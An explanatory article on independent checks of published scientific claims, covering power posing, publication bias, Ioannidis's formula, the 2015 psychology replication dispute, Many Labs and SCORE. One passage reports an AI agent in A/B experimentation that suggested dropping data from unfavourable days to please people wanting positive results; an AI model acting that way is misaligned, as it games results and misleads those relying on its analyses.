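# Independent replication and reproducibility checks on rewarded scientific claims

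## What counts as an independent check, and why rewarded claims need one

In independent replication, a reported scientific result is tested by people other than those who reported it. It is one of several checks on published research, some of which need a new experiment and some only the original data. Awareness of the subject grew after the epidemiologist John Ioannidis argued in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005) that most claimed findings are false. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* calls his essay a turning point. Researchers have since repeated many published studies. In SCORE, a recent programme covering the social and behavioural sciences, 49% of 164 papers replicated, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

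Most published results have earned someone a reward, which can be the publication itself, a grant or a job. Ioannidis suspected that researchers conduct many university studies only to qualify for promotion or tenure. Here, a rewarded claim is a result that has earned such a reward, the producer is the party that makes the claim, and the verifier is the party that checks it. A reward is not evidence of misconduct, but rewards tend to go to positive results, meaning those that show an effect, and the producer has considerable control over whether a study finds one.

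The Center for Open Science, in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), distinguishes three ways to check a claim. To test reproducibility, the verifier runs the same analysis on the same data. To test robustness, the verifier tries other justifiable analyses on the same data. To test replicability, the verifier investigates the same question with new data.

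### One small study, checked three ways

Carney, Cuddy and Yap (2010), in *Power posing*, claimed that briefly holding an open, expansive posture changes the body and behaviour. They randomly assigned 42 people to expansive or contracted poses and reported that the expansive group had higher testosterone, lower cortisol (a stress hormone), more appetite for risk and a stronger feeling of power. The study became famous, and people began to recommend the poses for doing better at work and in life.

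Even if posture had no effect, two groups of 21 people would differ a little in testosterone by chance. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so someone who tests an effect that doesn't exist still has a 5% chance of getting a significant result. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the claim is false.

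A significant effect can also be tiny. Effect size measures how large a difference is. A common version, Cohen's d, is the gap between two group averages divided by the spread of individuals within the groups. Statistical power is the probability that a study gives a significant result when an effect of a given size is real. It rises with the number of participants and the size of the effect. In a plain comparison of two groups of 21, a difference must reach a d of about 0.62 to be significant, and a study of that size would miss a real effect of d = 0.3 about five times in six.

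Carney, the study's lead author, later published a statement about it, which Decision Science News reprinted in *Power pose co-author*. She wrote that for risk-taking, the team had reported a p-value of .05 from a likelihood-ratio test. A verifier checking reproducibility would take the same participants' data, make the same exclusions and run the same test. They should get .05 again, and the claim would pass. That would rule out a typing error or an invented number, but it wouldn't show whether .05 was a fair summary of the data.

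Carney wrote that the more usual test for such data, Pearson's chi-square, had given a p-value of .052, just above the .05 threshold for significance, and that the team had reported a smaller value from another test. Credé and Phillips (2017), in *Revisiting the Power Pose Effect*, tested the robustness of the hormone results more systematically. They used a multiverse analysis, rerunning the analysis with different plausible rules for discarding outliers, definitions of the outcome and control variables. Whether an effect on testosterone or cortisol appeared, and how big it was, depended heavily on those choices.

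Testing replicability required new participants. Ranehill and colleagues (2015) tested 200, enough for more than 95% power to detect effects as large as the original ones. They found no significant effect on testosterone (p = .162), cortisol (p = .272) or risk-taking (p = .215), and the small differences in testosterone and risk-taking were in the opposite direction to the original claim. The effect on feelings of power did replicate (d = 0.34). Even that result is open to doubt because participants told to slouch may guess what answer the experimenter expects, as Simmons and Simonsohn (2017) point out.

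Carney now says she does not believe the effects are real. Her co-author Cuddy disagrees. In *The State of the Science*, Cuddy concedes that the study was small but denies that later work debunked it. For the hormone and risk claims, the new data are much better evidence than the old.

Other bodies use these words differently enough to mislead readers. NIH's *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025), a plan from the main US funder of medical research, defines replicability as getting the same result from the same experiment under the same methods and conditions. It reserves "reproducibility" for results that independent researchers confirm through multiple methods. Under that definition, rerunning Carney's numbers would not establish reproducibility. The Center for Open Science acknowledges that some of its "Reproducibility Projects" collected new data and were therefore replications. NNLM's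 *Reproducibility*, a glossary entry from a US network of medical libraries, treats the terms as near-synonyms whose meaning varies by research community. It is therefore safer to check what the verifier held fixed than to rely on either term.

### How reward selects for false and inflated results

Publication bias makes a set of supportive papers much weaker evidence than it looks, even when nobody lies. Suppose journals prefer significant results. A researcher might run five studies of an effect and publish only the one that comes out significant. Or five researchers might run one study each, and only the one who gets a significant result publishes. Either way, readers see one success and no failures.

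After the failed replication of power posing, Carney, Cuddy and Yap listed 33 supportive studies. Simmons and Simonsohn examined the distribution of the significant p-values in that list. If an effect is real, very small values such as .01 should outnumber values just under .05. If there is no effect and researchers have simply not reported their nonsignificant results, the significant values should be spread evenly. The 24 usable p-values fit the even spread. The studies' estimated average power was 5%, the rate at which studies would reach significance if there were no effect, and the upper end of the estimate's 90% interval was 14%.

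A producer can make the same selection within a single study by trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked, which researchers call p-hacking. Those who do it seldom feel they are cheating. Carney's team ran about 25 people, then 10, then 7, then 5, checking the result as they went, which she wrote seemed at the time like a way to save money. They also asked many questions about feelings of power and kept the ones that "worked". Each extra look or question is another test with a 5% chance of a positive result even when there is no effect.

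Selection also exaggerates real effects. *Why Current Publication Practices May Distort Science* compares this to auctions for oil rights. The firms' estimates of a reserve's size average out to about the truth, but the firm with the highest estimate wins and overpays. Published effects are also selected for being large, so they tend to be overestimates. If the true effect is d = 0.2 and a study has 50 people in each group, an estimate in the right direction must exceed roughly 0.4 to reach significance, which is about double the truth. According to Simmons and Simonsohn, when the true effect is zero and groups have between 5 and 35 members, the average significant estimate is 0.72.

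A surprising result from a small study therefore deserves less credit than the size of the effect suggests. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* calls it a fallacy to think that an effect must be strong if it showed up even in a weak study. But the winner's curse is not universal. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* compared prominent clinical studies with their replications and found no significant inflation of effect sizes. Low power and selection together produce the curse, so well-powered trials should be less affected.

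### What a positive result is worth

Ioannidis gave a formula for the share of positive findings that are true. Let R be the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that a field tests, α the significance threshold, and β the chance of missing a real effect, so that power is 1 − β. Leaving bias aside, the share, which he calls the positive predictive value (PPV), is:

PPV = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

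Pauker (2005) pointed out in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* that this is simpler to express in odds. A positive result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by the study's power divided by its significance threshold, (1 − β)/α.

If 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, R is 1/9. With 80% power and a 5% threshold, researchers who test each hypothesis once will detect 80 of the true ones and wrongly confirm 5% of the 900 false ones, or 45. Of the 125 positive findings, 64% are true. A positive result therefore raises the odds that a hypothesis is true from 1/9 to 16/9, a factor of 16.

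Now let the producers take five independent tries at each hypothesis and report any success. A real effect almost never escapes five tries. A false one stays negative through all five with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, which leaves 23% of the 900 with at least one success to report. Ioannidis's formula for n tries covers this case:

PPV = R(1 − βⁿ) / (R + 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ − Rβⁿ)

It gives 33%, because a reported success now multiplies the odds by only 4.4. The last two rows of the table show the results when a verifier then tests everything the five-try producers reported.

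| Procedure | True claims left | False claims left | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try per hypothesis | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Five tries, any success reported | 100 | 204 | 33% |
| Five tries, then one replication at 90% power | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Five tries, then a replicator who also takes five tries at 80% power | 100 | 46 | 68% |

A single honest replication removes ten true claims and all but ten of the 204 false ones. The replicator with five tries removes almost no true claims but lets 46 false ones through. Both replicators collected new data and would describe their work as replication.

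The result depends on statistical power and on the assumption that 100 of the 1,000 hypotheses are true. *The null hypothesis significance test and the dichotomization of the p-value* puts the median power of clinical trials at 13%, which in the one-try case would leave 13 true findings and 45 false ones. Yet the same review cites an estimate that only 13% of positive findings in published trials are false. If both figures are roughly right, a far larger share of the hypotheses tested in trials must be true than the example assumes. The example also assumes that the five tries are independent. Five analyses of one data set overlap, and would usually produce fewer false positives than five new experiments.

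*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis* (Goodman and Greenland, 2007) raised deeper objections. Ioannidis's calculations count a result only as significant or not, so they treat a p-value of .001 as no stronger evidence than one of .049. He also adds a term for bias, the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but are reported as findings. Setting it at 10% in the one-try example cuts the share of findings that are true from 64% to 39%, and Goodman and Greenland objected that applying so strong a penalty to every study prevents any of them from showing much. The designs that came out above 50% in his examples were the ones he had started at 50% or higher. In his *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, Ioannidis (2007) answered that the equations accept any threshold, and that even without bias most findings outside large randomised trials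 would probably fall below 50%. That estimate depends on his guesses about R, so the formula, though mathematically sound, cannot by itself establish the claim in his essay's title.

Ioannidis had argued that findings become less reliable as more teams enter a field. Goodman and Greenland replied, correctly, that extra studies do not make each study worse. Testing each of the table's 1,000 hypotheses five times produces about 400 true positives and 225 false ones, so 64% of the positives are still true. The share drops to 33% only when a hypothesis counts as confirmed after one success and the failures go unreported.

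In *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) calculated how replication raises the chance that a claim is true. If there is one true hypothesis for every ten false ones, and at least three of ten studies with 80% power find a significant result, the claim is true 90% of the time. At 20% power, the figure is 74%. Both figures assume that researchers report all the studies. In genetics, researchers had already found that of 166 reported links between genes and common diseases that had been studied three or more times, only six replicated consistently.

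### Independent in what respect

A check can be independent in its people, data, methods or incentives, and independence in one does not guarantee independence in the others. Credé and Phillips were new people working with old data. They could expose choices that the original team had stopped noticing, but they could not remove any chance effects in the sample of 42 participants. A laboratory that repeats its own experiment collects new data, but its researchers still have the same hopes for the result. In the original power-pose experiment, the people running the sessions knew the hypothesis. Ranehill and colleagues gave the posing instructions by computer so that their experimenter did not know which pose a participant was holding.

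Different methods matter because an exact copy of an experiment repeats its mistakes. Carney's participants learned straight after the gamble whether they had won an extra $2. Winning raises testosterone, and only people who took the risk could win, so winning may have caused the hormone result. An exact replication with new participants could have found the same result even if posture had no effect. Ranehill and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the second saliva sample before anyone learned the outcome.

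Incentives distinguish the last two rows of the table. A check helps when the verifier has neither the producer's freedom to keep trying nor the producer's motive to succeed. A motive to refute the claim is no better. Ioannidis noted that refuting a claim from a prestigious journal can be attractive, and a verifier who wants a refutation need only run a small study, because at 20% power, four out of five true claims will fail. Ranehill and colleagues had some freedom to keep trying, since they looked at the first 100 participants before deciding to recruit 100 more. But a second look makes a significant result easier to get, and they reported no significant result for hormones or risk, so that freedom cannot explain their findings.

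AI agents that earn reward for positive results raise the same problem. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) observes that agents can run analyses in minutes that used to take weeks. Five tries can therefore easily become five hundred. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps people run product experiments. The people wanted positive results, and in a number of sessions the agent suggested removing the readings from unfavourable days.

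## Psychology, 2015: one hundred replications and the dispute over what they showed

In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 authors, reported replications of 100 published psychology studies in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*. A sample of that size is a better guide to how often a field's results hold up than the failure of one famous study. About a third of the replications gave a significant result that matched the original. Critics blamed the replications rather than the original studies, and other researchers later reran some of the disputed experiments to test this explanation.

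The coordinators worked from the 488 articles in the 2008 issues of three leading journals, one covering all of psychology, one social psychology and one cognitive psychology. They first offered replication teams the earliest 20 articles from each journal and then released more in batches of ten, which limited a team's freedom to search for a study it expected to fail. Teams took on 111 of the 158 articles released and finished 100 replications by the deadline. Many of the others required unusual participants or equipment, such as macaques or brain scanners.

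By default, each team repeated the last experiment in its article and tested one key result. The team asked the original authors for their materials and for criticism of the planned protocol. It then publicly registered the protocol and analysis plan before collecting data, which removed most of the freedom to make several attempts and report only one. Afterwards a different analyst reran each team's analysis, and the project reported all 100 outcomes.

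### Fewer significant results, and smaller effects

Of the 100 original studies, 97 had claimed a positive result. Only 35 of these (36%) gave a significant result in the same direction when repeated. If every effect had been real and as large as first reported, the replications would have had 92% power on average, and about 89 would have been expected to succeed. Other measures of success gave rates from 39% to 68%.

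The effects were also smaller, on average, in the replications. The project expressed most of them as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. The average r was .403 in the originals and .197 in the replications. At an r of .40, one variable accounts for 16% of the variation in another, and at .20 it accounts for only 4%. The original effect was larger in 82 of the 99 pairs that the project could compare.

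Some of the failed replications may have tested real effects that were smaller than reported, so the 64% failure rate does not mean that 64% of the claims were false. The 92% power figure assumes that the original effect sizes were accurate, but the winner's curse tends to inflate them. A replication with 70 participants, about the typical number here, has only about 38% power to detect an r of .20. If every effect were real but half as large as reported, a success rate near 36% would be unsurprising. But weak, real effects should also have produced many near misses, and the 64 nonsignificant p-values were spread almost as evenly as they would be if there were no effects at all. A mixture of false claims and inflated true ones fits the results better.

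Studies with stronger original evidence were more likely to replicate. Of those with an original p-value below .001, 63% replicated, compared with only 2 of the 11 with a p-value above .04. Half the effects in cognitive psychology replicated, against a quarter in social psychology, and surprising effects replicated less often than unsurprising ones. The expertise of the replication team made little difference. The collaboration considered selection for positive results a plausible explanation. But a strong effect would also be more likely to replicate even in a poorly run study, so we cannot tell from this pattern alone whether the originals or the replications were at fault.

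### The case against the replications

Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*, argued that the same data were consistent with reproducibility being "quite high". Some replications of true effects fail by chance, so interpreting the number of failures requires an estimate of how many chance alone would produce. The collaboration had made that estimate as if each replication differed from its original only in drawing a new sample from the same population, but the differences were often much greater. One original study measured Americans' attitudes towards African Americans, and the replicators tested Italians. Another asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, and the replicators asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon.

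To estimate how many failures such changes would cause, the critics used data from Many Labs, an earlier project in which 36 laboratories tried to replicate the same 16 studies. They treated each laboratory's result in turn as the original and checked whether the other laboratories' results fell inside its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effect sizes compatible with its data. Only 65.5% did. By that estimate, about 34 of the collaboration's 100 replications would be expected to fail even if every original claim were true.

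Gilbert and colleagues also objected that the collaboration had tried to replicate each study only once. When Many Labs pooled the data from all its laboratories, 85% of the studies replicated. When Gilbert and colleagues instead compared each laboratory's result separately with the published study's interval, the success rate fell to 34%. The collaboration's method of single attempts could therefore make a sound literature look unreliable.

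Third, they argued that the changes had made the replications more likely to fail, rather than merely adding noise. Before collecting data, the collaboration had asked the original authors whether they endorsed the replication protocol, and 69% did. Studies with endorsed protocols replicated 59.7% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the rest.

Gilbert and colleagues later added an example in *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*. In the original study, white students at Stanford watched a video of Stanford students discussing admissions, in which one made offensive remarks about affirmative action. Viewers looked longer at a Black student in the group if they believed he could hear the remarks. The replicators showed the same video, in English, to students in Amsterdam and did not find the effect. They then removed the references to Stanford, repeated the study at a Massachusetts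 college and came close to the original result. The collaboration counted only the Amsterdam failure, and the replicators had rated that version "virtually identical" to the original.

### The collaboration's reply

Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016), in *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*, first corrected Gilbert and colleagues' claim that chance alone should put 5% of replications outside the original study's interval. That would be true only if the replications had infinitely large samples, because a replication's estimate also varies by chance. When two equally large studies measure the same effect, the 95% interval from one contains the other's estimate only about 83% of the time. On the collaboration's own measure, the expected rate of agreement was 78.5% and the observed rate was 47.4%. Gilbert and colleagues answered that a higher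 rate of chance failure helped their case, which is true, but it still leaves a gap of 31 percentage points between the expected and observed rates.

Random differences between laboratories also cannot explain why the effects shrank. In the Many Labs comparisons, about half the mismatches came from a "replication" with a larger effect than the "original", whereas 83% of the replications in the collaboration's data had smaller effects. By the critics' own figures, Many Labs results fell inside one another's intervals 65.5% of the time, but inside the published studies' intervals only 34% of the time. Differences in sample size may explain part of that gap. The rest suggests that the published studies differed from all the replications, whether because of selective publication or a change that every laboratory had made.

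Much of this argument depended on a poor measure. The collaboration counted a replication as successful when the original estimate fell inside the replication's confidence interval. Larger replications have narrower intervals, so adding participants can lower the success rate. The psychologist Daniel Lakens wrote on his blog that the collaboration had probably been mistaken to use this test, because no reliable benchmark exists for it (Lakens, 2016).

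The endorsement figures could also have arisen because authors who doubted their own results were less willing to endorse a replication. Even traders in a prediction market had foreseen failures from brief descriptions of the findings. In 18 of the cases without endorsement, the original authors had not replied. Anderson and colleagues added that original authors had recommended or endorsed three of the six changes that the critics singled out, and that the Italian replication had succeeded. They proposed revising the protocols that lacked endorsement, seeking the original authors' approval and rerunning the studies.

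### Testing the objection with new data

If differences between populations caused the failures, an effect that failed in one place should succeed in another. *Many Labs 2*, published in 2018, tested 28 classic and recent findings in 125 samples with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Reviewers approved the protocols in advance, and about half the samples received each protocol. Fifteen findings (54%) replicated, and tightening the significance threshold from .05 to .0001 removed only one of them. Most of the failures are therefore unlikely to be due to too few participants.

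*Many Labs 2* reported that the size of an effect depended more on which finding was being tested than on the sample or setting. The Center for Open Science's *28 classic and contemporary psychology findings replicated* adds that the findings that failed to replicate did so with little variation across samples. This is strong evidence against population differences as a general explanation for the failures. But the laboratories testing a given finding shared a protocol, so a flaw in the protocol that spoiled the effect would have spoiled it in every sample.

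Many Labs 5 tested that possibility by carrying out the proposal in the collaboration's reply. According to the Center for Open Science's *Replications of replications* (2020), 171 researchers took ten of the 11 studies whose original authors had raised concerns that the replicators did not fully address. They revised each protocol to follow expert advice and submitted it to peer review before collecting data. Laboratories then ran both the revised protocol and the 2015 protocol to compare them directly and detect any benefit from the revision. Each study involved three to nine laboratories, and the median total sample was about 1,280 people, compared with 76 in the originals.

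The revisions made almost no difference overall. The median r was .05 with the revised protocols and .04 with the 2015 protocols. It had been .11 in the 2015 replications and .37 in the original studies. Individual results varied more, as summaries in the Association for Psychological Science's *New Content from Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science* show. Five of the ten studies had featured in the critics' examples:

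| Original claim | Main change in the revised protocol | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People spot threats such as snakes faster than harmless animals | Three-year-olds and their parents, frogs for comparison, software that ran offline | No significant advantage for threats |
| People expect bad luck after "tempting fate", more so when distracted | Students at elite universities instead of online workers | No support for the original effects; similar results online |
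| Messages of acceptance or empowerment make people readier to reconcile | A story about a student instead of an employee | Partial replication, with the revised version only |
| Pressure to respond without bias weakens the link between implicit and stated racial attitudes | Americans instead of Italians | Effect reversed in the United States and absent in Italy |
| People look at a potentially offended person who can hear an offensive remark | A video about affirmative action shown first | Effect appeared, but smaller; the video did not increase it |

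The reconciliation study gives the critics some support, since they had objected specifically to the honeymoon story and a better story helped. The study of offensive remarks supports them in a different way. The Amsterdam failure wrongly suggested that there was no effect, although changing the protocol did not make the effect stronger.

The ten studies were a small and unusual group. The original authors had named particular problems with them, so they were a good test of whether greater fidelity would help. But most had already failed once, and Hans IJzerman, one of the researchers, pointed out that such studies might not improve whatever advice the experts gave. The project cannot show that expertise is irrelevant to complex experiments whose effects are known to be real.

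### Hidden moderators

A moderator is a condition that changes the size of an effect, such as the participants' age or country. When a replication fails, defenders of the original claim often suggest a hidden moderator, a difference between the two studies that nobody had recognised as important. They can be right. Researchers may adjust an experiment until it works on their own students, and almost any departure from that version could weaken the effect. Replications would then tend to find smaller effects, as they would under publication bias, even if the original result was real.

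The explanation is testable if its proponent names the condition and predicts what will happen when it changes. The objection to using Italians was testable because an effect that depended on American stereotypes should have reappeared in the United States. Country did matter, but the American participants showed the opposite of the original effect, so the difference between countries did not support the original claim.

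A defender could still reply that Americans had changed between 2008 and 2020. That would be a new hypothesis, and a reasonable one if it specified what had changed and who should still show the effect. Without those details, a similar reply could be made after any failed replication, because no two studies are identical. Anderson and colleagues noted that even the weather and the building differ. If any unnamed difference can excuse a failure, no replication can count against the claim, and the claim no longer predicts what the next experimenter will see.

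Defending a finding by showing that it depends on particular conditions also narrows it. If an effect appears only among students at one kind of university, the finding is about those students, and a paper that presented it as a fact about people in general claimed too much. Christopher Chartier, who worked on Many Labs 5, said that if the original findings are credible, the conditions needed to obtain them are not yet known. A hidden moderator is still possible, but the findings' defenders now have to identify it.

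### Where the dispute stands

The critics were right that the 36% figure is not psychology's replication rate. Gilbert and colleagues objected that the Open Science Collaboration had sampled two subfields from a single year and then let teams choose among the available studies, perhaps favouring those they expected to fail. The collaboration had itself acknowledged that the effect of selection was unknown. The choice of studies matters, since the first Many Labs project replicated 85% of its findings, the second 54% and the third 30%. The collaboration also agreed that one replication seldom settles a claim, and said it had not established any of the 100 effects as either true or false.

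The argument that reproducibility might be "quite high" has held up much less well. It holds only if poor fidelity and low power account for most of the failures, and in the ten disputed studies neither did. The critics also argued that the collaboration's data did not show that the original effects were inflated, because the replications had used different procedures and populations. That objection is hard to maintain for studies whose protocols were revised on expert advice and still gave a median r of .05. Detecting a correlation that small with 80% power would require about 3,100 participants. With 76, the median in the original studies, the chance of a significant result is about 7%.

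## The SCORE programme: three kinds of check on the social and behavioural sciences

Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), which began in 2019 and published its main results in April 2026, was much broader than the 2015 psychology project, which had drawn complaints for sampling two subfields in a single year. SCORE's 865 researchers applied all three kinds of check to papers from a pool of 3,900, which 62 journals had published between 2009 and 2018 in fields ranging from criminology to marketing. Most of the analyses they could rerun gave about the same numbers, and most analysts who tried their own methods agreed with the original conclusion. When researchers tested papers on new data, only about half replicated.

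DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded SCORE with a different aim. According to The New York Times (2026), Adam Russell, then a programme manager at the agency, wanted a kind of credit score for science that would show which findings were solid enough to base a policy on. Replicating studies by hand is slow and expensive, so he hoped that AI systems could produce the score. The project needed replications mainly to test the forecasts. People predicted the outcomes correctly about three-quarters of the time, and none of the three automated methods was consistently effective, so the checks have turned out to be more useful than the forecasts.

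In SCORE, the Center for Open Science drew the sample and coordinated the reproductions and replications, a laboratory at Eötvös Loránd University ran the robustness tests, and five other teams produced the forecasts. No forecasting team was therefore in charge of the tests used to evaluate its forecasts.

The organisers chose well-regarded journals and aimed to take five papers a year from each. Every paper had to support a claim in its abstract with a statistically significant result based on data about people. SCORE therefore covers only positive, quantitative findings and cannot show how reliable null results are.

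### Reproducibility depends first on getting the data

Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, started with 600 of the papers. They searched each paper, the publisher's website, online repositories and the authors' own pages, then emailed the corresponding author for anything missing. They obtained the authors' data for 144 papers, or 24%. For 38 more, they found the original source, such as census records, and could try to rebuild the data set.

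They tested 143 of these 182 papers. A claim counted as precisely reproduced if every statistic matched the published one, and as approximately reproduced if every statistic came within 15% of the published value and any p-value within .05. Of the papers tested, 53.6% reproduced precisely and 73.5% at least approximately. The looser standard is lenient about p-values, since a published .04 that came out as .08 could pass despite no longer being significant. When several analysts had checked the same claim, the rules for combining their results also favoured success.

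Whether a paper's results could be reproduced depended heavily on what its authors had shared. When analysts had both data and code, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately and 77% precisely. When they had to rebuild the data from public sources, the rates were 38% and 11%. For papers with data but no code, the rates were about 73% and 43%. These last two figures come from the accepted manuscript, whose counts differ slightly from the published ones.

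Someone who starts from census records has to guess which people the authors excluded and how they combined the variables. A wrong guess looks the same as an error in the paper, so the 38% is not the rate at which such papers report their numbers accurately. The 91% is for papers whose authors had handed over everything. About one in eleven of these still did not give results close to the published ones, which is harder to explain away, especially as these authors may well be more careful than average. Abel Brodeur, an economist who runs a separate reproduction project, the Institute for Replication, told The New York Times that he had seen similar problems and that some of the coding errors were "crazy".

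The choice of denominator affects the reproducibility rate even more than the definition of success does. The 105 papers that reproduced at least approximately are 73.5% of those tested, but only 17.5% of the 600 in the sample. Miske and colleagues point out that these figures measure different things. The higher one is closer to how often papers report their results accurately, while the lower one is how often an outsider who made a reasonable effort could confirm a paper's results. Neither figure helps a reader much in deciding whether to trust a paper whose data are unavailable.

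Journal rules on sharing data and code may explain some of the variation. In an exploratory analysis, Miske and colleagues found data for 16% of papers in journals with no such rules and for 66% in journals that required both data and code. Among the papers they tested, 40% of the first group reproduced precisely, compared with 72% of the second. But most journals with such rules were in economics and political science, where researchers may have been more willing to share anyway, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the field.

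### Many analysts, one data set

A paper's result can reproduce perfectly even if it depends on an unusual choice of method, as long as the paper records that choice accurately. Many-analyst studies check for this problem by giving several researchers the same data and question and letting each choose a method. These researchers have no published answer of their own to defend. The multiverse analysis of power posing also compared methods, but a single team chose which ones to include.

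Balazs Aczel and 490 co-authors ran such a study on 100 SCORE papers, with at least five analysts for each. The Center for Open Science reports that 34% of the reanalyses gave an effect within 0.05 of the original, measured in Cohen's d, and 57% gave one within 0.20. The analysts reached the original conclusion more often, in 74% of the analyses. In 24% they found no effect or could not decide, and in 2% they found the opposite effect.

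If the published effect was d = 0.40, a reanalysis that gave 0.46 would fall outside the narrow range, although few people would call the two results different. One that gave 0.22 would fall inside the wide range, although the effect had almost halved. One that gave 0.70 would fall outside both ranges and still support the claim. The 34% therefore makes the papers' conclusions look more fragile than they are, but it is a good reason not to take the size of a published effect literally, because a second competent analyst would usually have reported a noticeably different number.

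The 74% is a share of analyses, so it does not determine how many papers have a disputed conclusion. If each analyst independently had a 74% chance of reaching the original conclusion, all five would reach it for only 22% of the papers. If the disagreements were instead concentrated in a few papers, most papers would have unanimous support.

Counting analyses also gives careful and careless ones equal weight. *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many analysts studies* (Sarafoglou et al., 2024) presents an 18-item survey, developed with input from 37 experts, in which each team rates how well the research design suits the question and how strong the evidence is. The answers could help show whether a dissenting team found weak evidence for the claim or distrusted the study's design.

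### Replication with new data

For the third check, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers. Teams collected new data for 98 of the papers, and for the other 66 they found existing data that the original study had not used. An independent editor sent each team's plan to reviewers, including an original author if one agreed, and the team registered the approved plan before starting.

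SCORE asked for a "good faith" test of the claim, which did not have to copy the original study exactly. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it a decade later could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on whether the original claim was about Obama, presidents or leaders in general, which may not be clear from the original paper. The dispute over psychology's replications had centred on decisions of this kind. In SCORE, reviewers considered them before anyone knew the result.

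The most common criterion for success is a significant result in the same direction as the original. By that standard, 49.3% of the papers replicated (95% confidence interval 43.8% to 54.7%). A paper with several claims counted as the fraction of them that replicated, so two successes out of three contributed 0.67. When each claim counted equally, the rate was 55.1%. The total for the 164 papers was 81, compared with about 153 expected from the replications' average power if every original effect had been real and as large as reported.

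The effects were also smaller in the replications, with a median r of 0.10 compared with 0.25 in the original studies. A typical relation that had seemed to explain about 6% of the variation in an outcome now explained about 1%. As in 2015, the high power figures assume that the original effect sizes were accurate. A replication with 545 participants, the median here, has only about a 65% chance of detecting a true r of 0.10. Some of the failed replications therefore probably missed real effects that are much smaller than the original studies reported.

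In 9.7% of the replications, the result was significant in the wrong direction. Small effects cannot explain a rate this high, because chance should produce such a result only about 2.5% of the time even if the claimed effect does not exist. Some of these reversals probably reflect real differences between the populations or periods studied, as defenders of failed findings often suggest. Others could come from a flawed statistical model in either study, and if the flaw was in the replication, the reversal does not count against the original claim.

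Psychology, the field with the worst reputation for failed replications, was in the middle with a rate of 49%, compared with 42.5% in economics and 63% in education. There were only 13 education papers and 24 economics papers, so differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

Replications produced significant results at similar rates with newly collected data (48%) and existing data (51%). But the median effect size fell from 0.28 to 0.11 with new data and only from 0.13 to 0.10 with existing data. Replications with existing data did not produce many more significant results, probably because the original effects were small and some of the replications had low power. The two groups also came from different fields, with most of the new data in psychology and business, so the contrast does not show that existing data are better in themselves.

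### Why thirteen criteria disagree

Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria for success to the same replications and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Suppose a study of 100 people finds a correlation of 0.25 and a replication with 800 people finds 0.10, matching SCORE's two medians. The replication is significant in the same direction (p = .005), so it succeeds by the most common criterion.

Comparing the sizes of the two effects requires a confidence interval for each. The usual method converts r to a quantity z, whose error depends only on the number of participants, n:

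z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

For the original study, z is 0.255 and its standard error is 0.102. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of z, from 0.056 to 0.454, which converts back to correlations of about 0.06 to 0.43. The same steps give an interval of 0.03 to 0.17 for the replication. The replication's correlation of 0.10 is inside the original's interval, so the two studies agree on that test, but the original's correlation of 0.25 is well outside the replication's interval, so they disagree on the reverse test.

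The original study was imprecise enough to be compatible with almost any positive correlation short of a strong one. The replication was precise enough to rule out a correlation of 0.25. The table applies eight of the 13 criteria to this example and gives the share of SCORE papers that passed each.

| Criterion for success | Result in the example | SCORE papers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The two studies pooled show a significant effect | Pass: pooled r = 0.12 | 74.8% |
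| The replication is not significantly below the effect that the original had 33% power to detect | Narrow pass: that effect is r = 0.15 | 69.3% |
| The replication is inside a prediction interval that allows for error in both studies | Pass: 0.04 to 0.44 | 51.2% |
| The replication is significant in the same direction | Pass: p = .005 | 49.3% |
| The two p-values add up to less than .07 | Pass: .017 | 42.0% |
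| The replication is inside the original's 95% interval | Pass: 0.06 to 0.43 | 38.6% |
| The new data favour an effect over no effect by more than ten to one | Fail: well under ten to one | 35.5% |
| The original is inside the replication's 95% interval | Fail: 0.03 to 0.17 | 28.6% |

Pooling gives the highest rate because it includes the original result in the evidence. If the replication had involved only 200 people and found an r of 0.05, it would have been far from significant on its own (p = .48). Combined with the original, it would still count as a success, with a pooled correlation of 0.12 and a p-value of .04. Pooling makes sense if researchers publish all their results, but when they publish mostly the significant ones, original effects tend to be exaggerated, which makes the pooled result more likely to count as a success.

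The criterion with the lowest rate, which the Open Science Collaboration used in 2015, has the opposite fault, because it treats the original estimate as if it had no error. The example shows how this penalises precision. A replication with 150 people that found the same r of 0.10 would have an interval from −0.06 to 0.26. It would pass because that interval contains the original estimate, although it could not show that an effect exists. The much more informative 800-person replication fails. Interval criteria also fail a replication whose effect is much larger than the original's, although few people would count that against the claim.

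Only the significance test could be applied to all 164 papers, and one of the other criteria could be applied to just 108, so part of the spread comes from differences in which papers were included.

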